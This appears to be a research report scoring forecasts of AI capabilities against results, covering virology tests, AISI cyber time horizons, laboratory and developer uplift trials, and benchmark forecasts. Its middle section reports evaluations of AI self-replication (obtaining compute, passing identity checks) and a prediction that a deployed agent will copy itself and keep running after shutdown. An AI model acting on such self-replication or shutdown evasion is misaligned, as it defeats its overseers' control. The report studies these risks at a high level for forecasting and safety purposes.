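*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed and more than five years earlier than forecast. Superforecasters and experts expected similar dates, so knowledge of biology didn't help the experts avoid the error.

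### What the virology test measures

The VCT, developed by the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio, consists of 322 questions about practical problems in virology. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how its researchers built the test. Each question describes a laboratory situation, usually with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test measures written advice, not whether anyone could carry it out.

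SecureBio collected more than 500 questions from 68 virologists, who averaged almost six years of research experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. The researchers then removed any question a non-expert could answer by searching the web. They also left out a small amount of material they considered too hazardous.

For the human comparison, virologists answered questions that SecureBio had chosen to match their own specialities. They could use the internet. The AI scores below are for the whole test, and the last column compares each model with the experts on matching questions:

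| Test-taker | Score | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average | 22.1% | not applicable |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94th |

The percentiles are the fairer comparison because the experts and the models didn't answer exactly the same questions. In log-odds, o3's score was 1.01 higher than the experts' average.

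An average of 22.1% is low for people working in their own fields. SecureBio attributes it to the marking scheme, which reflects a consensus of several virologists that individual experts are often bad at guessing. Language models are trained on the writings of many specialists, so they may be unusually good at guessing that consensus. The researchers also noticed that models consistently disagreed with the official answer on a few questions. Some of those official answers could be wrong, so the true gap might be different.

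None of the scores in the table resolves the forecast, because respondents were predicting how AI would compare with a team, which can pool its members' knowledge and should do better than a typical individual. In a separate study of team performance with SecureBio, the Forecasting Research Institute found that o3 matched the top team. The institute's summary describes the threshold both as matching the team and as outperforming it. That difference could matter if the scores were nearly equal, but it could hardly explain a five-year gap between the forecast and the result.

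The VCT result is unlikely to be an accident of one test, because models have also beaten human experts on another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own private questions on laboratory troubleshooting. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a model first beat its human experts on them in mid-2024, and on questions with images in mid-2025.

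### Why the experts were so far off

Much of the error came from underestimating models that already existed. The first model to beat the median individual virologist, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also available before the survey, did better than three-quarters of the experts. If respondents had known this, they would probably have expected a model to match the best team well before 2030.

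The virology respondents had little chance to know how well AI already scored, because SecureBio published its AI scores after their survey had closed. They had to guess both the current level and the rate of progress. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had a starting score for every benchmark, and they could extrapolate even from the outdated one for Cybench.

Many virologists may also have had little experience with the models. SecureBio asked some participants in its test whether an AI system that matched them would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all said it would, but none of them was using a language model at work. These participants didn't make the forecasts, so their answers are only weak evidence about why the forecast dates were so late.

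This result also calls for caution for a statistical reason. In the spring of 2025, a capability that experts expected after 2030 could only have arrived early or not arrived yet, so none of the thirteen forecasts could have been shown to be too early. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that models had probably also met a second threshold, for long written answers about biological risk, but it would take until the 2030s to learn whether other forecasts were too early.

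As a rough calculation, suppose each capability had a median arrival time six years away and the same chance of arriving each month until it did. Each would have a 4% chance of arriving within four months. If the thirteen capabilities were independent, at least one would arrive that soon about 40% of the time, and at least two about 9% of the time. One early arrival is therefore compatible with reasonable forecasts, while two would be harder to explain. Models had already beaten most individual virologists before the survey began, which is stronger evidence of a mistake than one or two early arrivals would be.

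### From the test to the risk

The median expert expected the yearly risk of an epidemic to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. AI had already met that condition by April 2025, so the forecasts, taken literally, put the risk for 2028 at five times the baseline.

But the experts might not give the same answer again. Someone who didn't expect AI to pass the test until after 2030 may have imagined a far more capable system, one that could also plan and supervise laboratory work. On learning that o3 had passed, they could raise their estimate of the risk or decide that the test was easier than they had thought. Both responses are reasonable, and the survey doesn't show which one the experts would choose. SecureBio cautions that the VCT doesn't measure hazard directly, since virologists use all the methods it covers for ordinary research.

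The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts produce a live virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute can't score these estimates the way it scored the virology forecast, because the scenarios may never occur.

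### The UK's cyber trend

AISI has published a trend for cyberattack capabilities instead of collecting forecasts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports how quickly models' time horizons on hacking tasks are doubling. The horizons work like METR's, but the tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems.

AISI's main figure is the 80% horizon, which is how long an expert takes on tasks that a model would complete 80% of the time. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's is 16 minutes. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps the results comparable from year to year.

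AISI has revised its estimate of the doubling time once and then seen new models outrun it:

| Date | Estimated doubling time | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | First estimate |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | Counted from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared |
| May 2026 | No new estimate | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded both trends |

Horizons that double every 8 months grow 2.8-fold in a year, and those that double every 4.7 months grow 5.9-fold. Starting from 16 minutes, horizons would take more than three years to reach eight hours at the slower rate and just under two years at the faster one.

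The first revision doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up between November and February. AISI's earlier report described growth from early 2023 to mid-2025, while the later estimate starts in late 2024, leaving out the slower years before that. METR's doubling times also shortened when it left out older models. AISI had called 8 months an upper bound, which allows for faster progress, and had relied entirely on experts' guesses of how long the tasks take. By May it had timed people on more than a third of the tasks.

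The results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are harder to reconcile with either trend. The suite has six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Extending that by a little over seven months, to early May 2026, gives about 30 minutes on the slow trend and about 47 on the fast one. If the new models' horizons are eight hours or more, the models arrived well over a year before even the fast trend would have reached that level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not lie exactly on AISI's trend line, but doubling its horizon would raise the fast trend's figure to only about an hour and a half.

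### Why AISI didn't declare a new trend

AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The main difficulty was that the models had reached the limit of the test. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI couldn't measure how quickly their success rate would fall on longer tasks.

Six tasks are also too few to estimate a horizon precisely. A model that could solve 80% of all eight-hour tasks would solve all six in a random sample about a quarter of the time, so a perfect score is compatible with a horizon of eight hours or a much longer one. The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too, because AISI had timed only a few people on them.

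The fit before these two models was more stable. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results for software tasks, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. Software and hacking require related skills, and this agreement makes it less likely that the trend depends on an odd choice of tasks.

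The token limit probably makes progress look slower than it is. AISI found that recent models benefit more than older ones from a larger token budget, so a fixed limit holds back the newest models most. Without the limit, their success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. In earlier work, two weeks of concentrated effort to improve the software around a model also raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

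AISI's trends cannot strictly be scored as forecasts, because AISI says that its curve is not a prediction and it published the February estimate only after testing the models that exceeded it. Still, someone who extrapolated from the November estimate to decide when to strengthen a network's defences would have had far less time than expected, and switching to the February estimate would have helped only a little.

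### Dangers without scored forecasts

Scored forecasts of other dangerous-capability tests from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, even where the tests themselves have produced striking results.

Attacks on whole networks are one example. AISI tests these on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps on its own. In 2025 it reported that models still struggled with these multi-stage attacks. By May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. These networks had no active defences, and the model began with access to them. No registered forecast of either result seems to be public, so nobody can tell how early the results came compared with forecasts.

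A trend line plotted by release date, with one point per release, would have missed the second result, because the improvement came between two versions of the same model. The earlier version had failed to complete that range.

Self-replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there, is a similar case. AISI tests simplified versions of the skills this requires, such as obtaining computing power and passing identity checks. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did worse on the later stages, and AISI thought them unlikely to succeed in the real world. A forecast made in 2023 would have faced the problem that Epoch AI found in its backtest, which is that it is hard to predict from scores close to zero when they will start to rise.

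The clearest attempt at a persuasion forecast was the voided question about OpenAI's rating. Ten forecasters on Metaculus answered the same question in February 2025 and gave a 41% chance, almost the same as the survey's 40%.

Secrecy may be one reason for the shortage. AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks and often reports results without naming the models. This keeps useful information from attackers, but outside forecasters may not know what the test contains, what the current best score is, or when the next result will appear. The virology survey shows how badly forecasters can do without a current score. Testers could reduce the problem by publishing the latest score and asking for forecasts of the next one, which wouldn't reveal any tasks.

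A few forecasts are still open. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) estimate that Anthropic will declare its fourth risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in October 2027. Only three people have contributed, and a precautionary declaration could complicate this question, as one did the OpenAI question.

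The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicts that by 2027 a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after someone shuts down the original. Grading this prediction will depend on what investigators can establish and disclose, because it concerns a real-world event rather than a test result. The report graded five of its ten predictions from 2025 as partly right, a verdict much more open to dispute than a test score.

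## Forecasts of trials with human participants

Uplift trials measure how much AI helps the people using it, which a test score can't show. Forecasters made numerical predictions for two of these trials in 2025, one in a biology laboratory and one in software development. In both, AI helped the participants less than the forecasters had expected.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of their safeguards switched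 off. Participants received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work.

The main outcome was the share of each group that completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks are a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts. The last column divides the second success rate by the first:

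| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The 27% is the forecast success rate in the AI group, not the improvement from AI. The medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, slightly more than doubling it.

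The superforecasters' median forecast for the AI group was 11 points too high, and the virologists' was 35 points too high. The groups of forecasters were so small that the differences between them weren't statistically significant, but the same ranking appeared in more than three-quarters of random resamples of the data.

The superforecasters did better because they judged the difficulty of the tasks more accurately. The virologists expected many novices to succeed even without AI, so their forecasts implied the smallest relative benefit from AI, which was closest to the actual result. It isn't clear that either group was better at predicting how much AI would help.

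### Wrong forecasts or a small trial

Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group and 5 of the 76 in the internet group completed all three tasks. The AI group's result is low enough to reject the forecasts for that group. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 people should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been about one in 280. The internet group's result is more consistent with its forecast of 12%, since five or fewer successes would happen about 9% of the time at that rate.

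The way the researchers counted successes doesn't explain why the forecasts were wrong. They counted people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, which the forecasters may not have allowed for. But even among the 64 people in the AI group who attended regularly, the success rate was at most 6.3%. The researchers also relaxed the criterion for virus production after the trial, before they knew who had been in which group, but this can only have raised the success rates.

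The trial is much weaker evidence about the benefit of AI. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The forecasters' ratio of 2.3 lies inside that interval.

The trial was too small because its designers were even more optimistic than the forecasters. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, in which case 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The forecasters' medians imply that AI would multiply the odds by 2.7, so the trial had more than a one-in-four chance of missing an effect of that size.

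The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they estimated an 86% probability that AI helped at least somewhat. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The forecasters' ratio is near the upper end of that interval. The pooled analysis is weaker evidence than a planned test because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

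The AI group also made more partial progress. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a positive trend but no significant advantage on the full set of core tasks. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI. They probably also overestimated how much AI would help, but the trial can't show that AI was useless.

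The designers expected AI to raise the success rate for growing cells by 5 percentage points, but the actual increase was about 13 points. They expected a 27-point increase for assembling DNA, but slightly fewer people in the AI group than in the internet group completed that task. The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes when the DNA task required them to analyse sequences and choose materials.

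Some of the forecasters' error may have little to do with AI. The trial's researchers cite evidence that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects that social-science experiments will find.

### Risk estimates after the result

The forecasters had also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

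A small change in the forecast is reasonable because the trial tested novices using models from one summer, and an outbreak in 2028 could come from a trained biologist, a newer model or an accident unrelated to AI. People who had already expected novices to fail also had no reason to change their minds.

The forecasters did treat such trials as relevant to the risk. They gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. This is a smaller increase than the fivefold one that experts in the earlier survey associated with a model's success on a written virology test. The two surveys had different respondents, but it is still odd that a test score raised risk estimates more than direct evidence of novices succeeding in a laboratory.

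The forecasters now expect little change in future trials. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate is 7% in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% in a repeat in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 runs from 6% to 7.5%, a range only slightly wider than the 1.3 percentage points that one extra success would add in a group of 77. The forecasters may have over-corrected, since the first result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. Results from a repeat with 2026 models are hard to find.

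### The trial of software developers

The effect of AI was clearer in METR's trial with software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

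The outcome was the change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The researchers adjusted this for the difficulty of the tasks, using the developers' own predictions. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result, and paid them more for accurate answers:

| | Change in time | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
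| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

All three groups got the direction wrong, and the tasks took almost twice as long as the outside experts had predicted. The 95% interval for the measured change runs from +2% to +39%. The slowdown is somewhat uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, but the forecasts are far outside the interval. The experts did not have a different kind of programmer in mind, because the researchers had given them detailed information about the study and the projects.

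The developers' time estimates for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks were long. But they misjudged how much AI would help, and they still misjudged it after doing the work.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' over-optimism, their deep familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and the models' lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Most of these explanations wouldn't apply to someone starting a small new project, so the result doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general.

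### Later results with newer models

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, but AI had become so popular that the design stopped working. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

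METR (2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first study (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the data were those for which developers expected AI to help most.

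The first developers' forecast of a 24% reduction would now fit the estimate for the returning group. They may have foreseen the technology's effect but expected it too early. However, METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change, and the intervals are too wide to tell whether this explanation is right.

An outside analysis of the same data suggests that developers can at least tell which tasks AI will help with more. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

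Newer estimates are larger, but they don't come from trials that compare people with and without AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The gap may arise because people use AI for extra tasks that would have taken a long time by hand but aren't worth much, such as making an elaborate chart. On one version of the value question, the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

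METR (2026) also used an AI model to estimate how long work done by seven of its staff in January would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Later in the year, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered those answers very weak evidence too, and noted that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

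METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot that didn't require anyone to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because every participant had AI, this result measures the gain from a newer model over an older one and can't be compared with the forecasts for the first trial.

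### A model's score and a person's gain

The AI model o3 matched a top team on the virology test years before experts expected, but novices who could use o3 did far worse in the laboratory than forecast.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a novice succeeds only if they get correct advice, apply it properly and then manage the work by hand in the time allowed. The internet gives correct advice 40% of the time and a new model gives it 80% of the time. Novices apply correct advice properly half the time, and 20% of those who do so finish the work. The success rates are then

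internet: 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 4%

AI: 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 8%

A forecaster who expected the model to be right only 60% of the time would underestimate its test score by 20 points. If the same forecaster assumed that half of the novices could do the manual work, they would predict a 15% success rate for the AI group, which is seven points too high. A trial with only 77 people in a group would usually fail to detect the actual gain of four percentage points, or about three extra successes.

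How people use the model matters as much as its answers. Unlike experts, novices often can't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Physical skill is harder to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Novices gained much more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which people scored about the same with AI as without it, so some of the difficulty isn't physical.

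Even in programming, which needs no manual skill, how much AI helps a person depends on more than whether its code works. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for projects in their study, but it usually left out tests or documentation that the projects required. A benchmark that only runs the code could count such a solution as a success, even though a developer would still have to finish it. Developers in the study spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what the AI had written, and another 4% waiting for it.

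A trial's length can also change its result. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, so a shorter trial might have found a bigger difference on that task. A longer trial might have let more people in both groups finish all three core tasks, which would have made the comparison more precise.

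## Hits and misses by method and type of task

Many of the forecasts described so far can be counted together. The count includes a forecast if someone predicted a number for a named benchmark before the result was known, the median forecast and the outcome are both available, and its target date has passed. It excludes backtests, trials with human participants, OpenAI's risk ratings, and forecasts whose errors outsiders can't measure, such as OpenAI's for HumanEval.

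The condition about dates matters most because a question with a distant date can be settled ahead of time only by an early result. AI systems matched a top team of virologists on a written test, won Olympiad gold and probably passed the level experts forecast for 2030 on FrontierMath, all years ahead of the median forecasts. Counting such questions as soon as they are settled would fill the table with early results and leave out any late ones, which would still be open.

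Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored open questions another way, using a newer forecast in place of the outcome. In August 2023 Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would be above the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts in the Persuasion Tournament, and a 25% chance of the same for MATH. Neither seems to have happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave the two actual results probabilities of 7.2% and 9.3%. If those are the chances of a score at least that high, both results were just below the 95th percentile. The count excludes the tournament's forecasts because the Institute's summary gives probabilities but no scores.

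### The rules and the count

The interval rule counts a forecast as a hit if the outcome fell inside the forecaster's stated interval of at least 80%. In the 2025 survey, where respondents gave their own intervals, the outcome must fall inside more than half of them. If no interval of at least 80% is available, the median must be within 0.3 of the outcome in log-odds, which is about seven percentage points near 50% and two or three near 90%.

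The median rule ignores intervals and applies the 0.3 limit to every forecast.

Two of the measures, RE-Bench scores and time horizons, are not percentages. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) assumed a highest achievable RE-Bench score of 1.67, so scores divided by 1.67 can be converted to log-odds. For time horizons, the limit is a factor of 1.35, because an error of 0.3 in log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.35.

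| Method | Test | Lead time in months | Forecast | Outcome | Error in log-odds | Interval rule | Median rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | MATH | 10 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 | early | early |
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | MMLU | 10 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.44 | early | early |
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | Video recognition | 10 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 | hit | hit |
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | Robust image recognition | 10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 | hit | hit |
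| Hypermind contest, 2021 | MATH | 22 | 21% | 69.6% | +2.15 | early | early |
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | MATH | 34 | 31% | at least 69.6% | at least +1.63 | early | early |
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | MATH | 46 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least +2.82 | early | early |
| Hypermind contest, 2022 | MATH | 11 | 64.1% | 69.6% | +0.25 | hit | hit |
| Hypermind contest, 2022 | MMLU | 11 | 72.5% | 86.4% | +0.88 | early | early |
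| Steinhardt's judgement | MATH | 11 | 73% | 69.6% | −0.17 | hit | hit |
| Steinhardt's judgement | MMLU | 11 | 82% | 86.4% | +0.33 | hit | early |
| Metaculus crowd, 2022 | MATH | 11 | 74% | 69.6% | −0.22 | hit | hit |
| Metaculus crowd, 2022 | MATH | 35 | 88% | at least 94.8% | at least +0.91 | early | early |
| Blogger's scaling fit | MMLU | 1 | 79.4% | 86.4% | +0.50 | early | early |
| Pimpale and colleagues' trend | SWE-bench Verified | 11 | 87% | 80.9% | −0.46 | late | late |
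| Pimpale and colleagues' trend | Cybench | 11 | 66% | 82% | +0.85 | early | early |
| Pimpale and colleagues' trend | RE-Bench | 11 | 0.73 | 1.13 | +0.99 | early | early |
| METR's trend since 2019 | Time horizon | 11 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | 3.8 times | early | early |
| 2025 survey | RE-Bench | 12 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.08 | hit | hit |
| 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 | hit | late |
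| 2025 survey | Cybench | 12 | 62% | 82% | +1.03 | hit | early |
| 2025 survey | OSWorld | 12 | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 | hit | early |
| 2025 survey | FrontierMath | 12 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 | hit | hit |
| *AI 2027* scenario | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 85% | 74.5% | −0.66 | late | late |
| Metaculus crowd, 2025 | FrontierMath | 10 | 65.7% | 40.7% | −1.03 | late | late |

Under the interval rule, 11 of the 25 forecasts are hits (44%), while 11 results came early and 3 came late. Under the median rule, 7 are hits (28%), while 14 results came early and 4 came late. Four forecasts are hits only under the interval rule: Steinhardt's for MMLU, which misses the median rule's limit by 0.03, and three from the 2025 survey.

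The interval rule favors vague forecasts, and the median rule ignores the uncertainty that forecasters state. The limit of 0.3 is also arbitrary. Raising it to 0.5 under the median rule again gives 11 hits, 11 early results and 3 late ones, though for a different set of forecasts. The blogger's forecast is then barely a hit.

Early results outnumber late ones by more than three to one under either rule, but they are more evenly split among recent forecasts. Under the median rule, nine of the 14 forecasts made from 2021 to early 2023 had early results and none had late ones. Of the 11 made since late 2024, five had early results and four had late ones.

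### The 2025 survey as a share of real progress

An error in points or log-odds doesn't reveal how well a forecaster judged the pace of progress, since that also depends on the starting score. Dividing the forecast gain by the actual gain, both in log-odds, does:

share = (forecast − start) / (outcome − start)

A share of 1 is perfect, and anything above 1 means that forecasters expected too much progress. The last column gives the time the forecast gain would have taken at the actual pace:

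| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Share | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 1.06 | 0.51 | 2.1 | 25 months |
| Cybench | 35% | 1.11 | 2.14 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 1.53 | 2.10 | 0.7 | 9 months |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 12 months |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.94 | 11 months |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by seven points, about a third of the miss on Cybench. That looks small because the score was already high, but respondents expected twice as much progress as occurred. On Cybench they expected half as much as occurred, so they misjudged the pace by a factor of two on both benchmarks.

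The forecast was too high whichever starting point is used, but the twofold figure depends on starting from o3's 71.7%, which was the best of five attempts. The figure is 1.6 when starting from the 62% that the best single-attempt system had reached, and 1.4 when starting from the 55% that early respondents saw.

The five shares average almost exactly 1, so respondents were right about the overall pace on average. They were nearly right on two benchmarks, and their errors on the other three cancelled out. Errors also cancelled out within FrontierMath. Respondents who answered before o3 predicted about half of the actual gain from a baseline of 2%, while those who answered afterwards predicted about one and a half times the actual gain from 24%.

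### Types of task

Sorting the 25 forecasts by task leaves very few in most groups. Each cell gives hits, early results and late results, in that order:

| Type of task | Forecasts | Interval rule | Median rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam and mathematics questions | 14 | 5, 8, 1 | 4, 9, 1 |
| Image and video recognition | 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 3 | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 3 |
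| Software tasks by length (time horizon) | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Computer use | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cyber | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Research engineering | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The late results on SWE-bench Verified probably have more to do with that benchmark, or with how high people's hopes for it were, than with a general tendency to expect too much of AI in coding. METR's time horizons also come mostly from software tasks, and they grew much faster than the long-run trend over roughly the same year.

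The count excludes written biology and physical work, which are the two extremes. Experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030, but it did so in about two months. In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. This error of −1.91 in log-odds is almost exactly as large as the Hypermind crowd's miss on MATH in 2022, but in the opposite direction.

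### Trend lines against human judgement

Pimpale and colleagues' trend and the 2025 survey covered three of the same benchmarks at almost the same time. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, where the researchers had high-effort scores to work with, the two forecasts had nearly the same errors, with the trend slightly closer. The survey was far closer on RE-Bench, where the trend was based on scores that METR had obtained without much elicitation. The average absolute error was 0.77 for the trend and 0.55 for the survey, and the difference comes entirely from RE-Bench.

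Steinhardt's 2022 forecasts also allow a comparison between trend extrapolation and judgement, because he wrote down the trend before adjusting it. On MATH, he lowered the trend's 85% to 73%, which was much closer to the outcome of 69.6%. On MMLU, extending the old rate from the previous record gives 82%, the same as his adjusted forecast.

This evidence is not enough to rank the methods. A forecaster who knows the current score and the recent trend seems to do about as well as a fitted curve, and can do better with a good reason to expect progress to speed up or slow down. The Hypermind crowd did worse than either on MMLU in 2022.

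### Five explanations for the misses

New training methods explain only some of the results that came earlier than forecast, though they are the most popular explanation. Minerva's extra mathematical training raised MATH scores above the trend in 2022, and o3's long reasoning did the same on FrontierMath. But *AI forecasting two years in* found that GPT-4's MMLU record came mainly from scaling up, without document retrieval or better step-by-step prompting, and both the Hypermind crowd and the blogger guessed too low. Reasoning models should also have helped on SWE-bench Verified, but progress there was slower than forecast.

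Extending a trend doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Epoch AI saw in the Cybench rationales that some forecasters ignored the trend and argued from how hard the tasks seemed. Pimpale and colleagues extended the Cybench trend, but their forecast was still 16 points too low. METR's long-run trend is an even clearer example, since anyone who followed it was off by almost two doublings.

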